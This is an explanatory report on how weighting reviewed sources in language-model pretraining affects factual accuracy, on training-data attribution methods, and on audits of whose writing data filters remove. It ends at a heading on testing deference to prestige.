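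Scattered errors are less of a threat than a single error repeated widely. When each right solution competed with four different random errors, the model still assigned it 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone. Weighting is therefore more likely to show a benefit in tests on widespread myths than in tests on scattered errors.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests the effect of frequency more directly. The researchers further trained existing models on 4,000 sentences about pairs of fictional people with overlapping biographies. They started each run from the same checkpoint and changed only how often each person appeared. The models' preferences shifted towards the person who appeared more often. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports a similar effect within prompts, where repetition can reverse a model's preference for credible sources.

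Frequent facts can also crowd out rare ones that don't contradict them. Liu and colleagues give the example of a corpus that says brand A's shoes are red 1,000 times as often as it says brand B's are blue. A model may learn that shoes are red, whatever the brand. More training on correct facts does not always fix this. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PopQA from 13% to 30%, but lowered Llama 3 8B's from 24% to 13%. When the researchers also trained the models to give their most likely wrong answers a lower probability, the scores rose to 38% and 50%. Extra weight on reviewed text only adds training on correct facts, so it may do little for a rare fact that competes with a frequent one.

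Style influences which of two contradictory claims a model favours. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on contradictory biographies of 1,000 fictional people. The versions appeared equally often but in different styles. The model favoured the newspaper-style version over the social media version in 60.7% of cases and over the novel-style version in 63.9%. It also favoured correctly spelled versions over poorly spelled ones. A comparison of real newspapers with real forum posts would therefore favour the newspapers even if both were equally accurate.

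Li and colleagues traced such preferences to agreement with other text. They put the names of invented newspapers before some biographies and made one group of newspapers agree with most of the other documents. The model then favoured that group on people who did not appear in the other documents. They also reversed the preference for newspaper style over novel style by making the newspaper versions disagree with the majority.

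Word order can also affect the result. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked their models whom an alias stood for, the reliable tag made a difference only if the definition had put the alias before the person's name. A test that presents facts in only one form could miss a real effect.

A model can learn a claim from text that explicitly rejects it. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large Qwen model on documents that made a false claim, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the Olympic 100 metres, while repeatedly warning that it was false. The rate at which the model treated such claims as true rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% when the documents had no warnings. The effect persisted when the documents appeared to come from an unreliable source, according to a news report on the study, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit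 warnings that they're false*. When the documents also stated the correct fact, such as the name of the real winner, the rate fell to 39.9%.

This could be a problem for a developer who gives fact-checkers more weight, because a fact-check may retell a rumour at length before rejecting it. The developer should test the model on the rumours those articles discuss as well as on the facts they support.

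Results from invented facts may not carry over fully to real ones. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) compared models trained with and without contradictory facts. In GPT-2 XL, confidence in an answer rose steadily through most layers of both kinds of model, but fell again in the last few layers of those trained on contradictions. The researchers then tried to change the answer by copying in internal activity from the model trained without contradictions. In Qwen3-4B, the best attempt succeeded in 59% of invented conflicts but only 27% of real-world ones. A test of weighting should therefore include real disagreements with a documented answer, such as the corrected EU laws that Gracia used.

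## Tracing answers back to source documents

A controlled comparison can show that extra weight on reviewed text made a model more accurate, but not where a particular answer came from. Suppose a developer triples the weight of refereed articles and the model then gives the right dose of a drug. The model may have learned the dose from an article, from a pharmacy's page that copied the article, or from forum posts already in the corpus. If refereed articles rarely shape such answers, the extra weight could be more useful on other documents. Training-data attribution estimates which training documents caused or support a given output. It covers three questions that need different methods.

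| Question | Method | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which documents contain the answer? | Text matching or retrieval | The training text |
| Which documents made the model more likely to give it? | Gradient-based influence | The training text and the model's parameters |
| Which document can the model name? | Source tags learned in training | A change to the training itself |

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes corroborative attribution, the search for sources that support an answer, from contributive attribution, the study of how data shaped the model. If a model is asked for the dose of a drug, a forum post can contain the right dose but have had no effect because the model had already learned it, while an article about a related drug can have had an effect without containing the dose.

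### Searching for the answer's text

The simplest method searches the training data for the answer's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the Allen Institute's open OLMo models, whose training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

1. Find exact matches. The system finds every stretch of the answer that also occurs in the training data and is not part of a longer match. A sorted index of the whole corpus makes this fast.
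2. Keep the unusual ones. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps those with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23 stretches.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a search formula that rewards a document for sharing words, especially rare ones, with the question and answer.

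The first three steps, which take most of the computation, average about 4.5 seconds. In one example, the model states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the user can open a matching page and see its web address. A developer could look up each match in the review record and count how many come from reviewed documents. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it. The matching words could come from a page that quotes a claim to reject it.

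Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), an OLMo model's moral judgements had little exact overlap with its training data. Of the overlapping tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision, probably in part because decisions are short.

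Methods that search by meaning can handle rewording, but they may return documents that merely share the topic. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tests for this error. The researchers used language models to help write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented subjects, then further trained nine open models on the articles and several variants of each. Some variants reworded the facts. Others were decoys that kept the topic, name and style but removed or altered the facts needed to answer the test questions. The researchers then asked the models these questions, either plainly or in disguise, for example inside a role-play or surrounded by irrelevant text. Each method had to find the source of the model's response.

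| Method | Recall at ten |
|---|---|
| Strongest of eleven text-search methods | 37.3% |
| Text search combined with the model's internal activity | 42.3% |
| Ranker trained on responses with known sources | 52.2% |

Recall at ten is the share of responses for which a valid source appears among the top ten documents. On articles not used in its training, the trained ranker beat the best text search in 41 of 45 combinations of model and question style. It still missed the source of almost half the responses, in a collection far smaller than a web crawl. A developer would also have trouble training such a ranker on real text, because nobody knows the source of most answers. The test counts a reworded copy as a valid source, so it doesn't measure whether the ranker can distinguish a reviewed article from a blog post that paraphrases it.

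### Estimating a document's influence

Influence is the effect of a document on the probability of an answer. It is easiest to calculate for a single training step. The gradient of a loss lists how quickly the loss rises as each parameter increases, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. If ℓ<sub>d</sub> is the loss on document d, ℓ<sub>a</sub> the loss on answer a, and η the learning rate, then a step on d changes the answer's log-probability by approximately

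$$\Delta\log p(a)\approx\eta\,\nabla\ell_a\cdot\nabla\ell_d$$

The dot product multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. Suppose a model has only two parameters, η is 0.01 and the answer's gradient is (2, 1). A document with gradient (3, 1) gives a dot product of 7, so the answer's log-probability rises by 0.07 and its probability by about 7%. A document with gradient (−3, 1) gives −5 and lowers the probability by about 5%.

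Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, add up such products over every training step that uses a document. With enough memory, their fastest version takes hardly longer than ordinary training. They used it on a small GPT-2 model to measure the influence of a Wikipedia passage about a musician on newly written texts on similar topics. Among about 320,000 training texts, the passage ranked around 140th by influence but only around 21,000th by shared words.

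For a finished model, researchers use the influence function, which estimates how the answer would change if training had given the document slightly more weight:

$$\frac{\partial\log p(a)}{\partial\lambda_d}=-\,\nabla\log p(a)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_d$$

Here λ<sub>d</sub> is the document's weight in the training objective, which is the quantity a developer would adjust. The gradient ∇ℓ<sub>d</sub> describes how the document pushes the parameters, and ∇log p(a) describes how the answer's log-probability changes with them. The Hessian H describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Where it curves steeply, the rest of the data holds the parameters in place and one document can move them only a little, which the inverse H<sup>−1</sup> accounts for. H is far too large to compute for a model with billions of parameters, so every practical method approximates it.

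TrackStar, a method from Google DeepMind, turns this into a score that is practical for a whole pretraining corpus:

$$\mathcal{I}(d,a)=\frac{G(d)\cdot G(a)}{\|G(d)\|\,\|G(a)\|},\qquad G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla\ell_z}{\sqrt{V}}$$

- ∇ℓ<sub>z</sub> is the gradient of the loss on a text z, which can be a document or an answer.
- V is the typical squared size of the gradient for each parameter. Dividing by its square root keeps a few parameters with large gradients from dominating.
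- P is a random projection that compresses billions of numbers into 65,536.
- R approximates the Hessian. It also reduces the effect of whatever the test questions have in common, such as the phrase "is located in the following country".
- The denominator gives every text the same overall size, so that long pages don't win merely by having large gradients.

The result lies between −1 and 1. It ranks documents but does not measure a change in probability.

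### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used TrackStar to search a corpus of over 160 billion tokens for the documents that influenced an 8-billion-parameter model. They traced 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in, and compared TrackStar with ordinary search methods.

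They ran two tests on the ten passages that each method ranked highest for each fact. In the first, another model judged whether each passage stated the fact. In the second, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the right answer's probability |
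|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko, a search by meaning | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |
| TrackStar without R or equal sizes | 1.5% | 0.04 points |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated a fact, but TrackStar's passages had over 2.5 times the effect on the model. BM25's mistakes do not explain this difference in effect. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices.

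Many of the passages TrackStar retrieved could help the model guess a fact but did not state it. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. For the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage was a listing for a recording by an orchestra from Amsterdam. Chang and colleagues suggest that training on such passages leads the model to associate names with nationalities, or makes a common answer more likely in general. Even when a fact's two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, only about 40% of the top passages stated the fact. A few results were noise, such as a podcast announcement retrieved for the city where Cadillac was founded.

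The two kinds of document overlapped more as models got larger and trained for longer, so the gap may be smaller in today's largest models. The extra training step also measures the effect of training on a document once more at the end, which can differ from the effect it had originally. A textbook that taught the model a fact early on may have little effect by then, so a low score is weak evidence that a reviewed document was useless.

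### Influence by kind of source

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared the influence of encyclopedias, forums and code on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The researchers scored 5 million documents for influence. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones.

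Among the 50 most influential documents for factual questions, Wikipedia was five to six times as common as in the training data, and a collection of mathematics and trivia was 16 to 27 times as common. For mathematical questions, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange was 50 to 62 times as common. Other code was about twice as common as expected, mostly further down the ranking.

These figures show that Wikipedia is relevant to the factual questions and Stack Exchange to the reasoning questions, but not that giving these sources more weight would help. The same sources were also over-represented among the documents that lowered the answers' probability the most.

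Some documents without any sign of review also had high influence scores. For the height of Mount Everest, the top document was a list of trivia questions. For the name of a housefly's larva, a pest-control company's page ranked sixth. Both contained the right answer. But Ruis and colleagues chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong. They measured influence on whatever answer the model gave, so a document could get a high score for helping to produce a mistake.

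The value of a source also changes during training. When Wang and colleagues measured influence on a mathematical text, scientific preprints contributed far more than their share of the corpus. General web pages helped in the first steps, then did harm, and ended up with an influence near zero. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues measured how far each text moved a model towards its final parameters (*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, 2026). Across 18 versions of the Pythia models, texts about literature had a larger effect early in training, and texts about science and technology had a larger effect later. This supports changing a source's weight during training, but a model's final parameters also contain its errors, so moving towards them is not always an improvement.

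None of these studies separates peer-reviewed documents from the rest. A developer could do so by matching the scores to records of which documents were peer-reviewed, as long as they compare documents on the same subject.

### Teaching a model to name its sources

Source-aware training attaches an identifier to each document so that the model can later cite it. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tested this on 100,000 documents containing facts about invented people. They further trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on all the documents, used half of them to teach it to answer questions and cite sources, and tested it on the other half.

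The model named the right document first for 47.3% of its correct answers when each document's identifier followed every sentence. Placing the identifier only once, at the start or end of the document, worked poorly. The researchers think the model then links the identifier to the document as a whole instead of to each fact. Repeating the identifier added about 80% more tokens and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. But a single identifier at the end worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it.

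Khalifa and colleagues suggest limiting the overhead by adding identifiers only to sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. The citations would then be less informative about which documents influenced an answer, because a model that can name only Wikipedia articles might cite one for a claim it learned from a forum.

DebugLM uses one tag for a whole dataset. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five fine-tuning datasets, including medical conversations and questions about common misconceptions. The models learned to answer ordinary prompts normally and to add the dataset's tag when a prompt began with a special marker. The comparison methods had to identify the dataset using answers from models trained without tags.

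| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Sentence-BERT, a search by meaning | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| ROUGE-L, which compares word sequences | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| DebugLM | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Separate classifier with 1 billion parameters | 98.0% | 98.6% |

The separate classifier did best without access to the internals of the model that gave the answers. Topic and style alone can therefore produce a high score, and DebugLM may choose its tags the same way. Mo and colleagues disagree, because DebugLM stayed accurate when they turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, while the outside methods became far less accurate. But DebugLM still had the question, while a single letter gave the outside methods almost no information. If a developer used tags for "refereed" and "unrefereed" text, the model might attach the "refereed"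 tag to any answer that sounds like a medical journal.

### Using influence to revise a weight

Suppose a developer has given refereed articles more weight, but the model still gives a common wrong dose as often as the right one. The developer estimates how another million tokens from each source would change the log-probability of both answers. The figures are invented.

| Source | Right dose | Wrong dose | Difference |
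|---|---|---|---|
| Refereed articles | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Leaflets approved by the drug regulator | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Forum posts | +0.05 | +0.07 | −0.02 |

The difference between the columns is a better guide than the influence on the right dose alone. Forum posts raise the probability of the right dose more than refereed articles do, because they mention the drug often, but they raise that of the wrong dose even more. Replacing 10 million forum tokens with leaflets should raise the log odds of the right dose against the wrong one by 10 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.02, or 0.7, which would change even odds to about two to one. The refereed articles hardly affect these odds, so the developer has no reason to increase their weight for this purpose.

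The scores could not have shown which dose was right. If the developer had swapped the two column headings by mistake, the same calculation would have supported using more forum posts. The developer has to get the right dose from a source outside the calculation, such as the regulator's current dosing table, and use the review record to confirm that somebody checked the leaflets.

The predicted gain of 0.7 also assumes that the tenth million tokens help as much as the first, which repetition makes unlikely. Matlin and colleagues warn that the scores of individual documents may not add up to the effect of the group, and that text which helped a model in the past may no longer help it. They cite a 2025 experiment by Coalson and colleagues in which removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by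 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. A method that targeted individual tokens worked much better.

The developer should therefore try the new mixture on a copy of the model near the end of training, and compare it with a copy that continues on the old one. The test should include questions that weren't used to calculate the scores. Matlin and colleagues add that attribution should have to beat less demanding ways of choosing data when both use the same total computing resources, including those needed to calculate the scores. Those needs can be large, since TrackStar's index for a single corpus takes up 87 terabytes. If doubling the weight of every approved leaflet works just as well, the developer doesn't need influence scores to set the weights.

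## Checking whose writing the weights remove

Weights that make a model more accurate also change whose writing it learns from. A developer who favours peer-reviewed articles and large newspapers reduces the influence of people who publish elsewhere, including those who got their facts right. An auditor can measure this change before training starts, because the audit needs only the documents and their weights.

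### How to run a retention audit

1. Choose the groups and genres. They can be places, occupations, dialects or kinds of text such as poetry and reviews. The label has to come from something other than the score under test, such as a site's description of its owner.
2. Calculate each group's retention rate, which is the share of its documents that survives filtering. If the weights take values other than 0 and 1, compare each group's share of the total weight before and after.
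3. Repeat the comparison for documents on the same topic and of similar length.
4. Read a random sample of what each group lost.

Suppose a crawl holds 100,000 pages from each of two groups, A and B, and a filter keeps 20% of A's pages and 12% of B's. A page from B is then 60% as likely to survive as one from A. The table shows how extra weight for the surviving pages changes each group's share.

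| Treatment | Weight of A | Weight of B | B relative to A | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Drop the pages that fail | 20,000 | 12,000 | 0.60 | 37.5% |
| Drop them and triple every survivor | 60,000 | 36,000 | 0.60 | 37.5% |
| Drop them and triple only reviewed survivors | 40,000 | 18,000 | 0.45 | 31% |
| Drop nothing and triple the pages that pass | 140,000 | 124,000 | 0.89 | 47% |

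Tripling the weight of every surviving page doesn't change the two groups' shares, although the gap between them grows from 8,000 pages' worth of reading to 24,000. The fourth row assumes that half of A's survivors have a review record but only a quarter of B's do. The average weight of a survivor is then 2 for A and 1.5 for B, and the ratio falls to 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45. A filter and a review weight can therefore each look mild but combine into a large loss for one group. Extra weight does much less harm when no pages are dropped.

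A ratio of 0.6 can result from a difference in the topics A and B write about. Perhaps the filter keeps 28% of pages about politics and 4% of pages about local events, whoever wrote them. If two thirds of A's pages and one third of B's are about politics, and the rest are about local events, the filter keeps 20% of A's pages and 12% of B's. The developer should report the ratio both with and without an adjustment for topic, because even if topic explains the difference, most of B's pages about local events are still missing from the training data.

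Group B may also have posted more spam. If half of A's pages and 30% of B's are worth keeping, and the filter kept only pages from that set, then it kept 40% of the worthwhile pages in each group. The only way to check is to read the removed pages. Small samples can also mislead. The standard error of the 8-point difference is 1.6 points with 1,000 pages from each group, but 5.2 points with 100.

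### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter, which gives high scores to text that resembles Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. To see whose writing it favoured, they applied their version to 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers suit an audit because they are all the same genre and each school's address shows what kind of area it serves.

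The scores run from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged them for each school and used regression to separate the effects of several features across 968 schools.

| Difference between two otherwise similar schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Wholly rural county instead of wholly urban | −6.9 |
| All local adults have degrees instead of none | +5.9 |
| Local homes cost twice as much | +1.0 |
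| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public school instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. The regression predicts a gap of about 11 points between a school in a wholly urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees, and one in a wholly rural county, where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much.

These features explain only 14% of the variation between schools. The regression also omits topic and length, which strongly affected scores in a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces. In that analysis, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points. Some of the gap between rich and poor areas may therefore come from what the students wrote about and at what length. The sample is also limited to schools that used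 one website template. The gap in scores also doesn't directly measure the gap in retention rates, because GPT-3's developers sampled pages by score and let some low-scoring ones through.

A developer might accept the gap if the score measured something valuable. Gururangan and colleagues checked it against three kinds of human judgement:

- **Reliable news.** The test that found no significant difference between reliable and unreliable outlets gave a p-value of 0.085. With about 17,600 articles, that corresponds to a gap of roughly 2 percentage points at most. Whatever cut-off a developer chose, the filter would have kept nearly the same share of both groups.
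- **Essay grades.** On 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign students, the correlation between the filter's score and the examiners' grade was 0.12. The essay question mattered far more. Answers about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored 67 points higher than answers to the question used for comparison.
- **Literary prizes.** Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and drama scored lower than nonfiction and fiction. They even scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

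The filter's scores barely tracked any of the three measures, so it is hard to defend the gap between areas as a by-product of selecting more accurate or better writing. Prizes and exam grades have their own biases, though, and Pulitzer Prizes alone would be a poor basis for choosing training text.

### What ten filters removed from 10 million websites

School newspapers are a narrow genre. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied 10.3 million websites, using each site's "about" page to find out who ran it. They extracted people's roles from sentences such as "I am a designer and mother", and countries from the places named. They then tested ten filters on another page from each site. Six were quality filters and four were language detectors, which developers use to keep only English text.

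They considered a developer who keeps only the top-scoring 10% of pages and one who removes only the bottom 10%. If a filter ignored people's roles, every figure in the table below would be close to 10%.

| Quality filter | Kept most often in the top 10% | Removed most often in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| As for GPT-3 | Correspondents (38%), game developers (37%) | Home inspectors (33%), realtors (24%) |
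| Reddit-linked pages | Game developers (43%), game designers (39%) | Home inspectors (31%), residential specialists (27%) |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia, as for LLaMA | Correspondents (32%), mayors (30%) | Quilters (25%), home inspectors (24%) |
| Wikipedia | Laureates (35%), sopranos (33%) | Wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%) |

These are the extremes among 780 roles, and they mostly reflect topic. Wikipedia has many articles about opera and few about house inspections. In a regression with topic, length, continent and type of owner (person or organisation), many topics had larger effects on the quality scores than the owner's continent or type. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower with all five model-based quality filters, but the relationship was small.

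The sixth quality filter is a set of simple rules about length, repetition and symbols that DeepMind wrote for Gopher. It removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. When Lucy and colleagues read pages from heavily filtered topics, they found lists of product names and specifications that had probably accompanied pictures. A developer could reasonably drop many of these pages.

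The researchers expected organisations to do better than individuals because organisations can pay for editing, but nearly all the filters removed organisations' pages more often, even within the same topic. They also unexpectedly found no significant link between a country's economic output and its scores.

Geography mattered most for the language detectors. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Part of the reason is that 29% of the East Asian sites were about industrial equipment, a topic that scored low. But all four detectors still gave pages from Asia the lowest scores after the researchers controlled for topic and length. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names of people or places that the detectors mistook for foreign text. All the pages had already passed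 a loose test for English, so the study probably understates the loss.

### Newer filters, dialects and other languages

Most of those filters date from 2023 or earlier. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined how newer filters affect African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. They used a classifier to find African American Language in 12 training corpora. It made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-V2, which is lightly filtered, and 0.03% in FineWeb. In FineWeb-Edu, the educational selection from FineWeb, the share was 0.0009%, about a thirtieth of FineWeb's.

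They also compared the scores that 16 filters gave to texts in this dialect and in mainstream American English. Thirteen scored the dialect lower. Surprisingly, two of the other three had Wikipedia, a formal source, among their reference texts.

The count of 13 is weaker evidence than it seems. The dialect texts were about a third shorter on average, and the researchers did not match the texts by topic. The classifier that found them was also unreliable. When native speakers read texts from another corpus, C4, they found features of the dialect in only 31% of those the classifier gave a probability of 0.8 to 0.9, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a filter should remove.

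The choice of sample can distort the rates in an audit of harm filters. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters for hateful or sexual text on sentences that mention particular groups. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, a list of sexual words flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. The figures were 61% for women and 47% for men. Because these rates exclude sentences that no filter flagged, they don't show how often the filters flag mentions of a group overall. For example, the list's 99% rate for Central Americans means only that it flagged nearly all the sentences mentioning them that any of the filters flagged.

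An audit also requires reading the text. Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figure for typical flagged text could be lower. Quality filters are also no substitute for harm filters, since *What Are They Filtering Out? (2025)* found that they leave most toxic text in place. Quality filters that compare documents with a reference set removed 11% to 45% of mentions of named people, places and organisations, depending on the filter.

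Audits in other languages are scarcer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering removes minority dialects and smaller languages, partly because language detectors are unreliable for them. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) found that Romanian web text covers a different mix of topics from English web text (*Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*). An audit of a Romanian filter should therefore use the Romanian mix as its baseline.

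Sabolčec and colleagues tested finished models for cultural knowledge but did not measure which pages the filters removed from each place. The model with their adapted English filter and the model with a filter built from multilingual texts had almost equal overall scores, but their scores for single countries differed. The model with the adapted filter did better on questions about China (57.6% compared with 54.2%) and worse on Japan (71.7% compared with 79.2%) and France (57.1% compared with 64.3%). Differences this size may be noise if a country has few questions. Retention rates for pages from each country would be a more sensitive check, and the developer could calculate them without training a model.

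### First-person writing and a model's own style

Filters can also remove a style of writing, regardless of who wrote it. In the school newspapers, opinion pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower than others of the same topic and length. Similarly, English exam essays on whether to travel in a group, which often drew on personal experience, were among the lowest scoring. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) measured features of storytelling in about 13 million passages and found them unevenly spread across sources, topics and formats. Developers who change the mix of sources therefore also change how much storytelling a model is trained on, usually without measuring it.

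Such changes can affect what a model predicts well, as the weaker results of FineWeb-Edu models on social media showed. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) reports that perplexity on held-out text, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among, was 12.1 without a quality filter and 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu's.

It is much less clear whether extra weight on formal text makes a model write more formally or understand dialect less well. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, come closest to testing the effect of style. They sorted web pages by register (the kind of writing that suits a situation) and trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each. The model trained on news alone was among the worst on standard tests, while the one trained on opinion, such as reviews and blogs, came fourth. A mixture of instructions,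 descriptions and opinion did better than FineWeb. Editors usually check news stories, and nobody checks most reviews, so editorial checking may be a poor guide to test scores. But the tests covered knowledge and reasoning, and the researchers did not measure how the models wrote.

A developer could test this by training two models that differ only in how their training documents were weighted. The developer could ask both models the same questions in mainstream English and in a dialect, to see whether the weights widen the gap in accuracy, and compare how often their answers use "I" and "you", contractions and technical words, to see whether the style changes. The developer would need to consider the two results separately, because people may want a model to understand their dialect without imitating it. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots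 that replied in mainstream English.

### The case for filtering anyway

Nobody can collect a random sample of everything people have written, and Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is inevitable. An unfiltered crawl is also skewed, towards people with internet access and companies that publish many pages.

Filtering also makes models better for the same amount of computing, as FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM showed. This holds in some languages with less text. *Repetition over Diversity (2026)* found that German models learned more from several passes over a small, strictly filtered set than from one pass over a larger, less strictly filtered one. A worse model would be less useful to everyone, including the groups whose writing the filter removed.

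The advantage may shrink as computing power grows. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models of different sizes on a random 670-million-token sample of a web crawl, with and without each of five filters. Small models did best with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters reached a lower loss on the unfiltered sample after enough passes. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped.

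The researchers estimate that training on a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations before it beat training on a standard filtered version. That is about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, so developers have good reason to keep filtering for now. The experiment also measured loss, and the researchers expect a model to still learn a falsehood if enough documents repeat it.

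The case for filtering is strong, but it doesn't justify every difference in how much of each group's writing is removed. Removing spam and removing quilters' writing can both raise the average score, and a developer may be able to keep most of that gain while avoiding most of the skew between groups.

### Remedies for a skewed selection

The developer can keep the highest-scoring pages within each topic and format instead of applying one cut-off to the whole crawl. In the example of politics and local events, keeping the top 16% of pages on each topic would keep 16% of each group's pages, as long as the two groups' pages scored equally well within each topic.

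Wettig and colleagues provide the best evidence that this doesn't have to make a model worse. They sorted a web crawl into 24 topics and 24 formats and trained 1-billion-parameter models on different selections.

| Selection | Average over nine tests |
|---|---|
| Random pages | 51.6 |
| Random pages, with FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats | 53.8 |
| FineWeb-Edu's highest-scoring pages | 54.2 |
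| Random pages, with a mix tuned to two of the tests | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu's highest-scoring pages within the tuned mix | 56.2 |

The second row shows that 84% of FineWeb-Edu's gain came from changing the mix of topics and formats, compared with only 35% for the DataComp-LM classifier. The last two rows show that choosing pages by score still added 1.6 points when the mix was fixed, so a filter can be useful without changing how much of each genre is kept. However, the researchers tuned the mix to raise test scores. They did not test a mix that protected poetry or local news, which might score lower.

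A developer can set a minimum share for a group. To raise B's share from 37.5% to 45% in the first example, the developer would have to admit about 4,400 more of B's pages or train on the existing 12,000 about 1.4 times each. Admitting more pages adds variety but lowers the standard for including them.

A floor is risky when the surviving text represents the group badly. Native speakers judged that 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American Language were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be human writing, and others were companies' social media posts that imitated the dialect. The native speakers also judged that about a quarter of the dialect texts reinforced stereotypes, although they seldom agreed on which ones. Repeating this material would teach the model a caricature. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than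 the filter, and recommend involving speakers of the dialect in that choice.

**Wider reference sets.** Adding poems to the texts a classifier treats as good should raise the scores of poems. Turki and colleagues widened a reference set to many languages and more kinds of text, and the average score rose from 37.5% to 38.6% for their Spanish models and from 41.9% to 42.4% for their Chinese models. So widening the set doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But its effects are hard to predict, as with the two Wikipedia-based filters that favoured African American Language. The developer therefore has to repeat the audit after each change.

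**Published criteria.** Gururangan and colleagues ask developers to document what they select and why, and Stranisci and colleagues want word lists to come with figures on how often they flag each group. Publication lets people outside the company find a skew that the developer missed or ignored, though it doesn't restore lost text. It also takes little work, since the websites in *AboutMe* already have labels for topic, role and country. The published figures should include sample sizes and rates within each topic.

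Thresholds within genres are the most sensible first step, because they address the largest measured cause of the skew and have been compatible with higher test scores. They will not correct a weight based on review records. The audits described here all tested filters based on a page's text, but a page's review record depends on whether its author had access to a journal, editor or publisher. A developer who gives reviewed documents extra weight should therefore recalculate each group's share after applying it.

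## Testing whether the model defers to prestige

Giving reviewed documents extra weight may teach a model to favour the names attached to them. If a journal is right more often than a blog, a model should give the journal's claims more credit. Favouring a source becomes a fault, called credentialism, when the model gives a claim more credit for its source's standing than that standing warrants as evidence.

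### How much a name should count

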